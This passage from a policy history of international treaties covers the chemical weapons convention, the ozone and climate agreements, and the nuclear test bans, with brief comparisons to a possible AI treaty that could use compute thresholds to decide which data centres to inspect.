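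The main obstacle was inspection. In 1984 the United States proposed a multilateral treaty in Geneva with inspections at short notice. The Soviet Union opposed this until August 1987, when Mikhail Gorbachev's government accepted mandatory inspections. The United States resumed production of chemical weapons that December after an 18-year break, despite the duty to negotiate and the progress in the talks.

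Iraq had used gas against Iranian troops, and in 1988 it killed thousands of Kurdish civilians with gas at Halabja. Both superpowers had reason to worry that chemical weapons would spread, because many states could make them.

On 23 September 1989, the US and Soviet foreign ministers signed a memorandum in Jackson Hole, Wyoming, on exchanging data and testing inspections. In the first phase, each government told the other the types and amount of chemical agent it had and where it made and stored them. Each could temporarily withhold the locations of stores holding up to 2% of its stock. Officials also visited some of the other side's military and industrial sites. The second phase added detailed inventories and five inspections by each side (two routine, one trial challenge and two challenge inspections), according to a US fact sheet archived as FAS's *U.S.-Russian Wyoming Memorandum of Understanding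 on Chemical Weapons* (1996). The first phase ended in February 1991, but the two sides exchanged detailed inventories only in 1994, after states had signed the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), so only the first phase could have helped the convention's negotiators.

On 1 June 1990, President George H. W. Bush and Gorbachev signed a bilateral agreement to destroy chemical weapons. The *Agreement Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1990), published by the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, required both countries to stop production and begin destruction by the end of 1992. Each had to destroy half its stock by the end of 1999 and hold no more than 5,000 tonnes of agent by the end of 2002. Inspectors would stay at each destruction plant while it operated. The two governments planned to settle the inspection procedures by the end of 1990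 but missed that date, and the agreement never entered into force.

The United States and the Soviet Union had also agreed on a plan for the last of their chemical weapons stocks. Each would reduce its stocks to 500 tonnes within eight years of a global treaty entering into force. A special conference would then decide whether enough states had joined for the remaining stocks to be destroyed within two years. Approval required a majority that included every attending state that had declared its chemical weapons by the end of 1991 and joined the treaty promptly. Both the United States and the Soviet Union could have met these conditions, which would have given each a veto over the final step.

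Other governments objected because this would have allowed some states to keep chemical weapons and barred the rest from having them, as the NPT does with nuclear weapons. In May 1991 Bush dropped the demand and committed the United States to destroying all its chemical weapons under the treaty. Negotiators in Geneva completed the text in September 1992. *Chemical Weapons Convention*, a US government summary, reports that the signing followed 25 years of UN negotiations.

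The superpowers' understanding came before the final text but did not determine all of it. The Wyoming memorandum used definitions from the draft convention already under negotiation in Geneva, and the wider membership removed the special conference. The bilateral deal never became law, but it helped because by 1990 each government had seen the other's figures and publicly accepted inspectors.

### How the chemical convention works

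Like the BWC, the CWC defines weapons by purpose. A toxic chemical, or an ingredient for making one, counts as a chemical weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose and the type and quantity fit that purpose. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine and protection against chemical weapons. Chlorine for treating water is legal, for example, but it becomes a chemical weapon if a state puts it in a bomb.

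The CWC adds quantities that inspectors use to decide where to look. Its three schedules group chemicals by the danger they pose and how widely industry uses them.

| Schedule | Examples | Declaration required | Routine inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: few or no peaceful uses | Sarin, VX, mustard gas | All production sites, except laboratories making under 100 grams a year for research or medicine | All declared sites |
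| 2: some industrial use | Thiodiglycol, used in inks and to make mustard gas | Sites handling over 1 tonne a year, with lower thresholds for the most toxic chemicals | Over 10 tonnes a year, again with lower thresholds for the most toxic |
| 3: large-scale industrial use | Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide | Sites making over 30 tonnes a year | Over 200 tonnes a year |

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), a state may hold no more than one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total for permitted purposes. States must also declare large plants that make unlisted organic chemicals, since they could convert some of them to make weapons. The ban on weapons applies at any quantity, so a kilogram of sarin made for an attack breaches it even though routine inspections might never find it. An AI treaty could likewise ban dangerous systems and separately use a compute threshold to decide which data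 centres to inspect. Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, names the CWC as one model for a draft AI treaty.

Each party sends its first declarations within 30 days of joining and updates them every year. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) compares these declarations with what its inspectors find. Inspectors examine plant records and equipment and may take samples. When a state is destroying weapons, they watch and measure the amounts destroyed.

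A challenge inspection covers sites that a state has not declared. Any party can request one anywhere on another party's territory, and the accused state cannot refuse. The OPCW's executive council can stop an inspection that it considers frivolous or abusive, but only if three-quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours. The inspected state gets 12 hours' notice before the team arrives in the country and can use "managed access" to protect secrets, for example by covering equipment or turning off computers. It must then make every reasonable effort to show by other means that it is not hiding a violation.

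No party requested a challenge inspection in the CWC's first 25 years. The threat of one may deter cheating, but this is difficult to show. A government that requests an inspection risks embarrassment if the inspectors find nothing, and the accused state may request one in return.

### What the parties destroyed, and who broke the rules

Eight states declared a total of 72,304 tonnes of chemical weapons. Russia declared about 40,000 tonnes and the United States about 28,000. The OPCW verified the destruction of all of it, and the United States was the last of the eight to finish, on 7 July 2023 (Wyoming Public Media, *The world is officially 'free' of chemical weapons. Here's what that means*, 2023).

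The United States and Russia were both late in destroying their chemical weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention set a deadline of April 2007 and allowed extensions only until April 2012, but Russia did not finish until September 2017. In 2011 the other parties voted to let the work continue with extra reporting. Only Iran voted against this. The precise deadlines made the breach obvious, but because inspectors could see the stocks shrinking, the delay did not lead other states to suspect that either country was secretly keeping its weapons.

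Syria's breach was much more serious. It joined the CWC in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons. International investigators later concluded that its forces had used sarin and chlorine after joining, which showed that its declaration had been incomplete or that it had made more. In 2017 Russia vetoed the renewal of a joint UN and OPCW investigation. The parties to the CWC can decide by a two-thirds vote, and in 2018 they gave the OPCW power to name attackers itself. They suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021. Under the BWC, a Security Council veto would have left the parties no comparable way to respond.

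In 2018, Britain accused Russia of using a Novichok nerve agent against Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, in Salisbury. OPCW laboratories confirmed Britain's identification of the chemical, and Russia denied responsibility. The Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules did not yet list Novichok agents, but its purpose-based definition already covered them. The parties added them to Schedule 1 in 2019. Destroying declared stockpiles had not removed the ability to make small amounts in secret.

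### Why only one ban came with inspections

Low military usefulness made the CWC easier to accept. Troops with masks and suits can survive many gas attacks, and both superpowers had nuclear weapons. The US Congress had ordered the destruction of most of the ageing American stockpile in 1985, eight years before the treaty, so not all of the tonnes destroyed can be attributed to the treaty. American officials thought biological weapons had little use either. Low military usefulness therefore helps to explain why governments gave up both kinds of weapon, but not why they accepted inspectors only for chemical weapons.

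Industry's interests explain more of the difference between the chemical and biological treaties. Chemical companies helped governments design and test inspections in the 1980s because they wanted to protect their reputation and avoid clumsy rules. The CWC restricts trade in some chemicals with states outside it. It could enter into force once any 65 states had ratified it, whether or not they possessed chemical weapons, so it could have started without the United States. American companies would then have lost business, and they pressed the Senate to approve the treaty. The United States ratified it four days before it entered into force. Drug and biotechnology companies faced no comparable trade penalty if their countries stayed outside the biological protocol, and American firms worried more about losing secrets during visits.

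Ease of inspection probably mattered most. An army needs tonnes of nerve agent for a campaign, which takes large plants and known ingredients that inspectors can trace. A biological programme can keep a small culture in a freezer and grow a stock from it within weeks, so no quantity of bacteria works as a threshold the way a tonne of a listed chemical does. AI partly resembles both, because training a frontier model requires a large and visible data centre, but anyone who obtains the finished model can copy it.

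Better relations between Washington and Moscow helped the CWC but were not enough to secure the biological protocol, which the parties began negotiating in the same decade. The two powers had never settled how to inspect biological sites, as the collapse of the visits to Russia showed. The protocol's failure in 2001 therefore fits the claim that leading powers must agree first, but it fits equally well with the view that biological weapons would have been hard to check whatever the two powers agreed.

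## Ozone and climate framework conventions

The states that banned biological weapons postponed inspections and then never agreed on them. Governments postponed even more when they set out to protect the ozone layer. Their 1985 framework convention did not limit any chemicals, but two years later they signed a protocol that required them to halve their use of the main ozone-depleting chemicals. Governments also began with a framework convention for climate change in 1992, with much weaker results. Singapore has proposed a framework convention for AI.

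### A duty without numbers

Ozone high in the atmosphere absorbs ultraviolet radiation that can cause skin cancer. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam, drift up to the ozone layer and break apart, releasing chlorine that destroys ozone. The United States banned CFCs in aerosols in 1978. The European Community (EC), the forerunner of the European Union, instead froze its production capacity, which cost its companies little because they were not using all of it.

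When governments negotiated an ozone convention, each side wanted the rest of the world to adopt the policy it already had. The European Commission's *Annexes to COM(1984)549* (1984) record "grave disagreement" between the EC and the United States at a January 1984 session, and no solution. States therefore adopted the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer in March 1985 without controls on ozone-depleting substances.

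*Article 2*, from the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP), sets out the convention's general obligations. Parties "shall take appropriate measures" against harm from activities that modify the ozone layer, but only within their means and capabilities. They need to limit an activity only "should it be found" that it has or is likely to have adverse effects, so in 1985 a government that did nothing about CFCs could have said the harm was still unproven. The firmer duties were to do research, share data and cooperate on future protocols.

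At the end of the conference, the United States and its allies introduced a separate resolution authorising UNEP to reopen negotiations after a workshop on the costs and effects of possible controls, with 1987 as the target date for a binding protocol. *Ozone Diplomacy* (2019), an essay that draws on the memoir of the chief American negotiator, Richard Benedick, reports that European industry opposed the resolution and that many governments were "at best unenthusiastic". The EC accepted it anyway. Although the resolution was not binding, it gave negotiators a subject and a date, whereas Article VI of the NPT sets no date for disarmament.

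### The bargaining over cuts

Negotiations on the protocol began in December 1986. In his US Senate testimony, *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* (2005), the former negotiator Benedick called the European Community (EC) the main opponent of controls. He said it relied on data from a few companies, chiefly ICI in Britain, Atochem in France and Hoechst in Germany, and that his team once came across an official EC instruction on Atochem's letterhead. Benedick was the EC's opponent in these talks, but the EC's own papers also show caution. Its opening paper, *Protection of the Ozone Layer* (1986), proposed to proceed in stages, and the guidelines its ministers agreed in March 1987 started with a freeze on production, according to Hansard (1987).

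The scientific case was still incomplete. In May 1985, British scientists had reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, but most researchers regarded it as an anomaly that their models could not explain. Thirty years of measurements showed no statistically significant loss over the middle latitudes, where most people live.

American companies accepted international controls before European ones did. A coalition of about 500 producers and users of CFCs endorsed them in September 1986. These companies had good reason to prefer a treaty, which would put their foreign competitors under the same rules. Congress was considering bills to cut CFCs by up to 95% in the United States alone, and a court case might have forced the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to act. The Senate voted 80 to 2 for a treaty with a prompt cut of at least half. A U.S. State Department paper from 1987 says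 that West Germany and Japan had begun to rethink their positions after high-level American approaches.

The Reagan administration was divided. Documents in the National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (2024) show that the Interior Secretary and several other officials opposed any cut beyond 20%, as did the EC, Japan and the Soviet Union. In May 1987 the president's economic advisers estimated that a freeze followed by a 20% cut would prevent about 992,900 deaths in the United States, with benefits about 100 times the costs. They estimated that a further 30% cut would save another 78,700 lives. Reagan approved the larger cut in June.

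In the final dispute, in Montreal in September, the EC wanted to be treated as a single unit, but the Americans feared that some of its twelve members would then ignore the treaty. New Zealand proposed a compromise, which delegates referred to Washington and Brussels, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Impasse Broken; Formal Approval Due Today*. EC members could meet their consumption limits jointly, but only if all twelve and the EC itself joined. The Soviet Union got a clause that let it count factories already under construction and in its national plan. Twenty-four countries and the EC signed on 16 September 1987.

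### The protocol, clause by clause

The original text, in the UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), covered five CFCs and three halons, which are related chemicals used in fire extinguishers. It gives each chemical a weight based on how much ozone it destroys compared with CFC-11. A country multiplies its tonnes of each chemical by the weight and adds up the results separately for CFCs and halons. Consumption is production plus imports minus exports. CFC-115 has a weight of 0.6, so cutting 1,000 tonnes of CFC-11 counts the same as cutting about 1,670 tonnes of CFC-115. Governments could therefore choose the cheapest cuts within each group.

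The 1987 Montreal Protocol required parties to hold CFCs at their 1986 level from July 1989, then reduce them to 80% of that level from July 1993 and 50% from July 1998. Halons were to stay at their 1986 level from 1992. The last CFC cut would happen automatically unless two-thirds of the parties, representing two-thirds of the consumption, voted to stop it, so its supporters did not need to win another vote. A late UNEP draft would have made cancellation easier by setting the threshold at half the world's consumption.

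**Entry into force.** The protocol would take effect on 1 January 1989 if at least eleven parties, together accounting for at least two-thirds of world consumption in 1986, had ratified it. The United States had wanted a threshold of 90%, which would have made it less likely that American companies faced limits while large competitors did not. But it would also have let any country or bloc with more than 10% of consumption block the protocol. With the two-thirds threshold, blocking it required more than a third of consumption, so the United States, which accounted for about 30% of the world's CFCs, could not do so alone. It ratified in April 1988. The EC and most of its members ratified only in the second half of December, just in time for the planned start.

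**Adjustments.** The parties can tighten the limits on chemicals that the protocol already covers. They must first seek consensus, but the original text let two-thirds of them decide if they represented at least half of the parties' consumption. This condition kept small users from outvoting parties that accounted for more than half of the total. An adjustment binds every party, without ratification, six months after the UN formally notifies them. The United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996) records that the parties adopted new limits on 7 December 1995 and that most took effect for all parties on 5 August 1996. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it.

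**Trade with non-parties.** Each party had to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from non-parties within a year of the protocol's entry into force, and bans on products containing them were to follow. From 1993 a party could no longer subtract exports to non-parties when calculating its own consumption, so CFCs that a company sold to a non-party counted towards its country's limit. A non-party was exempt from the import bans if it showed that it complied with the limits and reported its data, so the bans did not penalise states merely for staying out of the treaty.

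A developing country that used less than 0.3 kg of the chemicals per person could delay each step by ten years. The 1987 text promised technical help but no fund. The U.S. State Department cable *Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (October 1987) reported that China seemed pleased with these terms and would sign, while India had sent only a silent observer to Montreal. An Indian diplomat had told Benedick, "Rich man's problem – rich man's solution." But neither country joined on the original terms. Pacific Northwest Laboratory, an American research centre, found that many developing countries were waiting for concrete aid.

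In London in 1990, the parties created a fund to pay developing countries' extra costs of switching to other chemicals. Rich countries pledged $160 million for the first three years, and another $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The trade bans probably mattered more to countries that exported goods made with CFCs, such as South Korea.

The Montreal Protocol allows no reservations. A state can withdraw with one year's notice once it has been bound by the limits for four years, but Finke finds that none has done so. Parties report their own data each year, and the protocol provides no inspectors. When Russia said in 1995 that it would miss the deadline for ending CFC production, other parties restricted its exports and donors paid to close its CFC factories, which stopped production in 2000.

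Self-reporting later failed to reveal a larger breach. In 2018, atmospheric scientists found that emissions of CFC-11 had been rising for several years, although reported production was close to zero. They traced much of the increase to eastern China. China acted against illegal producers, and emissions fell again. Governments could detect the breach without entering a factory because CFCs can be measured in the air.

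### Later tightening and results

The original cuts were too weak. In March 1988 an international scientific panel reported that ozone had already declined over the populated northern hemisphere, and the evidence now clearly implicated CFCs and halons. Chlorine in the upper atmosphere stood at three parts per billion and was rising. According to Benedick, the Antarctic loss would have been permanent even if that level had stabilised, and recovery required a return to two parts per billion. The parties used the adjustment clause to bring the cuts forward.

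| Meeting | CFC limits for industrial countries, relative to 1986 | Main chemicals covered or added |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | 20% cut from mid-1993, 50% from mid-1998 | Five CFCs, three halons |
| London, 1990 | 50% cut by 1995, 85% by 1997, none from 2000 | Other CFCs, carbon tetrachloride, methyl chloroform |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | 75% cut by 1994, none from 1996 | HCFCs (weaker substitutes for CFCs), methyl bromide |
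| Kigali, 2016 | No change | HFCs, which do not harm ozone but warm the climate |

Developing countries had until 2010 to stop using CFCs.

The EC resisted a 50% cut in CFCs in 1987, but in June 1990 a British minister said it wanted an 85% cut by 1995–96 and a phase-out by 1997 if possible (Hansard, 1990). The chemical companies had also changed their position. NJIT's timeline *Additional Dates of Interest* notes that DuPont, the largest producer, refused a request to stop making CFCs in March 1988, then announced three weeks later that it would stop as substitutes became available.

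The parties have since phased out about 99% of the controlled chemicals, according to UN figures. The encyclopedia article *Montreal Protocol* cites projections that ozone will return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and 2066 over Antarctica. The EPA estimates that the treaty will have prevented about 2.3 million skin cancer deaths among Americans born between 1890 and 2100. The fall in the chemicals has been measured, while the recovery dates and the EPA estimate come from models.

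### Whether a bilateral deal came first

The United States and the EC, the two largest producers, had not reached an agreement before the ozone talks began. They were still in open dispute when states accepted the general duty in 1985, and they settled their differences inside a UN negotiation, partly on a proposal from New Zealand. In the nuclear and chemical cases, by contrast, Washington and Moscow worked out important terms between themselves before the wider treaty was finished. The ozone protocol bound the main producers within four years of the convention and then became stricter, which makes it the strongest counterexample to the claim that duties on all states stall unless the leading powers settle terms first.

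A defender of the claim could reply that the deal that mattered was still the one between Washington and Brussels, wherever they made it. This is partly right, since the two also agreed on faster cuts in March 1989, before the London meeting, while developing countries objected to the cost. But a treaty can bind two powers only if both consent, so if any agreement between them counts, the claim is true of every successful treaty and has no predictive value. The multilateral setting also mattered, because it provided the 1987 target date and because the trade bans would have had little force with only two members.

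The American position weakens the counterexample more. *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein 2007) argues that some countries, including the United States, would have gained from cutting CFCs even if nobody else did. The United States could therefore act safely without first trusting the EC. If it had cut alone, its companies might have lost sales to European ones, but Europe would not have gained a military advantage. The ozone case shows that a framework convention can work without a prior bilateral deal when the leading power loses little by restraint, but it is weaker evidence about technologies where each side fears falling behind.

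Sources disagree about how much the treaty did to make cutting CFC use cheap. Benedick says that the 1987 targets were beyond the best technology of the time, and that companies found substitutes because the treaty guaranteed a market for them. AT&T, for example, helped to develop a circuit board cleaner from citrus fruit. But DuPont had researched substitutes in the 1970s, and Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, writes that DuPont and ICI played an important part in shaping what governments asked for. The two accounts are compatible, because companies could see that substitutes were possible but had little reason to pay for them until governments restricted CFCs.

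### The climate convention and Kyoto

Governments adopted the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change in 1992, and it entered into force in 1994. Its objective is to stabilise greenhouse gases at a level that prevents "dangerous" human interference with the climate, but the convention does not define that level. Industrial countries promised policies "with the aim of" returning their emissions to 1990 levels, a phrase that the United States accepted because it avoided a binding target.

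In 1995 the parties agreed to negotiate targets for industrial countries and no new commitments for developing ones. In July 1997 the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against accepting limits unless developing countries also took them on in the same period. The protocol adopted in Kyoto that December still required industrial countries to cut emissions to an average of about 5% below 1990 levels over 2008–2012, with a 7% cut for the United States. President Clinton's government signed the protocol but never sent it to the Senate, and President George W. Bush rejected it in 2001.

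Kyoto's entry-into-force clause resembled Montreal's. It required 55 ratifications, including industrial countries that had produced at least 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States, which had produced 36%, did not ratify. The protocol could still enter into force, but only if Russia, which had produced 17%, ratified. Russia did so in late 2004, after the EU had agreed to support its entry into the World Trade Organization.

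The protocol therefore started in 2005 without the United States, then the largest emitter. China was a party but had no binding target, and it overtook the United States in annual emissions soon afterwards. Canada withdrew in 2012, when it was far above its limit. The countries that remained bound by targets met them as a group, helped by the collapse of Soviet-era industry. Global emissions from fossil fuels still grew by about half between 1990 and 2012. The parties agreed on a second round of targets in 2012, but too few states ratified it for it to enter into force until 31 December 2020, the day the round ended.

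### The 2014 announcement and Paris

On 12 November 2014, after months of private talks, Presidents Obama and Xi jointly announced climate targets in Beijing that were not legally binding. The United States intended to cut emissions by 26–28% below their 2005 level by 2025. China intended its carbon dioxide emissions to peak around 2030 and to get about 20% of its energy from non-fossil sources by then.

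The clearest evidence that this bilateral arrangement eased the Paris Agreement is their shared wording. The old division between industrial and developing countries had blocked a successor to Kyoto for years. The joint announcement said that duties should differ "in light of different national circumstances", which allowed them to change as countries grew richer. The phrase appeared in the decision of the UN climate conference in Lima a month later, and in almost the same form in the Paris Agreement, which states adopted in December 2015. The two governments ratified the agreement together in September 2016. They produced about 38% of the emissions that counted towards its entry into force, and it took effect that November, less than a year after its adoption.

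The Paris format was already taking shape before the announcement. In 2011 the parties had committed to negotiating an agreement by 2015 that would apply to all of them, and in 2013 they had invited all states to propose their own contributions. The EU had set its 2030 target a few weeks before the Beijing announcement. The parties might well have reached an agreement in Paris without the bilateral deal, but probably with more dispute over China's obligations and a slower start.

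The agreement is also much weaker than Kyoto's targets would have been for these two countries. Each party must submit a target and pursue measures towards it, but it chooses the target itself and does not break the agreement by missing it. American negotiators insisted on this, and on the last day they had "shall" changed to "should" in the sentence on economy-wide targets for developed countries, because a binding target would have needed the Senate's approval. Even the duty to submit a target has been hard to enforce. New targets were due in February 2025, and Finke notes that only 57 of 194 parties had submitted one by September.

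The understanding between the United States and China also did not survive changes of government. President Trump announced in 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement. The agreement allowed notice only three years after its entry into force, and withdrawal took another year, so the United States did not leave until November 2020. President Biden rejoined in February 2021. Trump gave notice again in January 2025, and the United States left again in January 2026. That same month, his administration announced that it would also leave the 1992 convention. No other state has withdrawn from the Paris Agreement. The agreement may have survived partly because it demands little, since a government that dislikes its target can set a lower one or miss it.

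### What climate lacked

*Of Montreal and Kyoto* attributes much of the difference between the two protocols to American self-interest. The US government's analysis found that the benefits of limiting CFCs far exceeded the costs. American officials thought limits on greenhouse gases would have high costs at home and largely benefit other countries and later generations.

CFCs were easier to restrict than fossil fuels, partly because the market for them was small and the few companies that made most of them could also sell the replacements. Fossil fuels supplied around four-fifths of the world's energy when states negotiated Kyoto, and many of the companies and countries that produced them had nothing comparable to sell instead. The ozone negotiators could also threaten to ban imports of CFCs and refrigerators, but a similar ban for carbon would have covered almost everything that countries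 trade.

Financing was also easier to arrange for ozone than for climate. Legal Planet's *Climate Change, Ozone Depletion, and the New York Times* (2019) points out that rich countries gained enough from protecting the ozone layer to pay poorer ones not to build CFC industries. The likely victims of climate change, by contrast, are relatively poor and cannot pay wealthy emitters to stop.

Some of the difference came from the drafting. Montreal gave developing countries a ten-year delay, after which the same cuts applied to them. Kyoto set no limits for them and no date for accepting any, which was the Senate's main complaint. Montreal's adjustment clause let its parties tighten a limit for everyone by vote within months, while Kyoto required a new round of ratifications for each set of targets. States would probably not have accepted such a clause for climate, however, because votes on a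 country's fossil fuel use would have affected much of its economy.

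## Nuclear test bans among three powers and among all states

After the United States rejected the Kyoto Protocol, the protocol could not enter into force without Russia. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) of 1996 lets any one of 44 states block its entry into force in the same way, and thirty years after its adoption it is still not in force. An earlier test ban, which the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed in August 1963, needed ratification only by those three states and took effect within ten weeks. But it allowed underground tests, which all three carried out for decades.

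### The dispute over inspections

In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb exploded at Bikini atoll with almost twice the predicted force, and the fallout sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Public pressure for a test ban grew, and the UN General Assembly passed a dozen resolutions on the subject, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere*. A ban was difficult to verify because, although open-air tests spread radioactive debris that other countries can collect, a small underground test may produce only a tremor that looks like an earthquake.

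Scientists from eight countries met in Geneva in the summer of 1958 to design a monitoring system. They proposed 170 to 180 control posts on land, which they expected to detect 90% of underground tests down to five kilotons. Inspectors would have to visit the sites of some tremors whose cause was unclear. The three nuclear powers opened treaty talks there on 31 October and soon stopped testing.

Much of the argument that followed was about how many inspections to allow. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) traces the numbers through declassified American documents. In the early 1960s, the standard American figure was 20 inspections a year, enough to check about a fifth of the unidentified tremors on Soviet territory. The United States later came down to seven, and Kennedy was willing to consider five. The Soviet Union never offered more than three.

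The American demand rested partly on a mistake. Air Force analysts had overestimated how often small earthquakes occur in the Soviet Union, which inflated the number of tremors that inspectors would need to check. The work was so secret that no one found the error for years.

Better data might not have produced a deal, though, because the two sides also disagreed about what inspectors were for. Eisenhower saw inspection partly as a way to get "qualified observers" into a closed country, and Khrushchev wanted to keep them out. He wrote in his memoirs that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position".

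The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961 and the United States followed two weeks later. The two countries tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962. The three-power talks ended in January 1962, and the new Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee soon reached the same impasse over inspections.

### Ten days in Moscow

The United States had proposed a test ban that exempted underground tests in 1959, 1961 and 1962, and the Soviet Union had refused each time. On 2 July 1963 Khrushchev called for such a ban. The JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* points out that leaving out underground tests removed the need for on-site inspections, because each side could already detect tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water with its own equipment. Talks opened in Moscow on 15 July and finished ten days later.

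Relations had also improved since the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, and both governments worried about new nuclear powers. Kennedy hoped that a treaty would isolate China, which was close to its first test, while the Soviet Union was more concerned about West Germany.

The United States, the United Kingdom and the Soviet Union negotiated a test ban among themselves for more than three years and failed. They agreed on the 1963 treaty after they narrowed the ban to tests that each could detect from outside the others' territory. Limiting the talks to three powers was therefore not enough to produce agreement, though the treaty is often taken as evidence that a few powers can agree where a larger group cannot.

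The treaty was open to all states from the start, and 125 are now parties, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The later members had little power to change it, because any amendment needs the approval of a majority of the parties, including all three founders. In 1988 six governments, led by Mexico, proposed an amendment to ban underground tests as well. The parties met to discuss it in January 1991, but the United States had made clear that it would block any such change.

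The three founders of the 1963 ban stopped testing in the atmosphere, but France and China refused to sign. France conducted 50 atmospheric tests in the South Pacific up to the mid-1970s, and China conducted 23 between 1964 and 1980. Australia and New Zealand took France to the International Court of Justice in 1973. *Unfinished Business* (Johnson 2009) recounts their argument that so many states had accepted the ban that it had become customary law. The court avoided that question and held in 1974 that France had bound itself by publicly promising to stop atmospheric testing. France moved its tests underground.

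Burr and Montford call the treaty a public health success, but also argue that it eased arms development by making underground tests routine. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff had supported ratification only on conditions that included further testing. More than two-thirds of all nuclear tests took place after 1963.

The next step was the bilateral Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in July 1974. It limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the force of the Hiroshima bomb. Checking compliance with a threshold requires measuring the size of an explosion, which is harder than detecting one. In the 1980s the United States accused the Soviet Union of exceeding the limit, partly because American analysts had misjudged how well the rock under the Soviet site transmitted seismic waves. The treaty entered into force only in December 1990, after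 the two governments agreed to let each other take measurements at the test sites.

### How 44 states got a veto

Negotiations on a complete ban began in January 1994 in the Conference on Disarmament, a UN-linked body in Geneva that works by consensus. The Soviet Union had held its last test in 1990 and the United States in 1992. The new treaty would ban every nuclear explosion, however small, but not "subcritical" experiments, which use nuclear material without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction.

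Johnson, who reported on the talks from Geneva, describes how the negotiators neglected the entry-into-force clause until the last few months. They had many options:

| Proposal | States that would have to ratify |
|---|---|
| Japan | Any 30 |
| Australia and Indonesia | Any 60 |
| Sweden | 40, including the five nuclear-weapon states |
| Russia | 65, including every state with nuclear reactors or research programmes |
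| Britain, at first | All members of the Conference on Disarmament |
| United States, one of two ideas | If the treaty was not in force after two years, states that had ratified could waive the requirement, provided the five nuclear-weapon states were among them |

Britain, Russia and China insisted that the treaty must not enter into force without India, Israel and Pakistan, which had nuclear programmes but were outside the NPT. The British ambassador, Michael Weston, argued that requiring a simple number of ratifications gave no guarantee that any of the states that mattered would join. Mexico called the American waiver "multi-hostage taking", because each of the five nuclear-weapon states could still prevent the treaty from entering into force. China also objected to the waiver, saying it discriminated against the nuclear-weapon states.

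Under the final text, the treaty enters into force only after 44 named states ratify it, all of them members of the conference that had nuclear power or research reactors. The list included India, which had warned for months that it would not sign, objecting that the treaty permitted subcritical tests and set no timetable for nuclear disarmament. *Powerful nuclear norms trump tinkering with treaties*, published in The Strategist, calls the clause a strategic error and reports that India had said it would let other states adopt the treaty. India then saw the clause as pressure on its sovereign right to stay out. Its ambassador, Arundhati Ghose, said that countries that insisted on listing India "did not want the Treaty to enter into force".

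IPPNW's *30 years later* (2026), a history by an international doctors' group, records that the talks ended without consensus on 9 August 1996. Australia took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it on 10 September by 158 votes to 3. The vote bypassed India's block on adoption, but the text still let India block the treaty's entry into force.

### Thirty years without legal force

All five nuclear-weapon states signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty on the day it opened for signature, 24 September 1996. Britain and France ratified it in 1998 and Russia in 2000. The US Senate rejected it in October 1999, with 48 votes for and 51 against, when ratification needed a two-thirds majority. Opponents doubted that anyone could detect very small tests or that American warheads would stay reliable without testing. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, saying it was matching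 the American position, but it remains a signatory.

Nine of the 44 ratifications required for the test ban treaty to enter into force are now missing. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Russia and the United States have signed but not ratified, while India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed. Tonga became the 179th state to ratify in the summer of 2026, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026), but it is not one of the 44.

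Signatories set up a preparatory commission in Vienna to build the monitoring system without waiting for the treaty to enter into force. The commission now runs more than 300 stations and laboratories. The stations record ground tremors, underwater sound, low-frequency pressure waves in the air, and radioactive particles and gases. About 20 stations detected North Korea's first test, a small one, in October 2006, when the network was only 60% complete.

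However, the treaty's on-site inspections can begin only once it is in force. In 2026 the United States accused China of conducting a very small nuclear test at its Lop Nur site in June 2020, which China denies. The seismic data are inconclusive, according to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026), and nobody can demand an inspection to settle the matter.

Testing has nearly stopped all the same. The counts below are approximate, because some tests consisted of several explosions.

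| Period | Nuclear tests worldwide | Test limits |
|---|---|---|
| 1945–49 | 7 | None |
| 1950s | 290 | Three-power moratorium from late 1958 |
| 1960s | 705 | Moratorium ends in 1961; treaty of 1963 |
| 1970s | 550 | Threshold treaty signed in 1974 |
| 1980s | 440 | None added, apart from a Soviet pause in 1985–87 |
| 1990s | 57 | National moratoria; CTBT signed in 1996 |
| 2000s | 2 | CTBT not in force |
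| 2010s | 4 | CTBT not in force |
| 2020 to October 2026 | None confirmed | CTBT not in force |

The CTBT did not cause most of this fall, since Moscow and Washington had stopped testing when the Cold War ended, before the negotiations began. Since the treaty opened for signature, only India, Pakistan and North Korea have openly tested, and none of them has signed it. This is partly because a government that plans to test has a reason not to sign. But France and China tested during the negotiations and stopped before signing, and the prospect of the treaty gave both a deadline.

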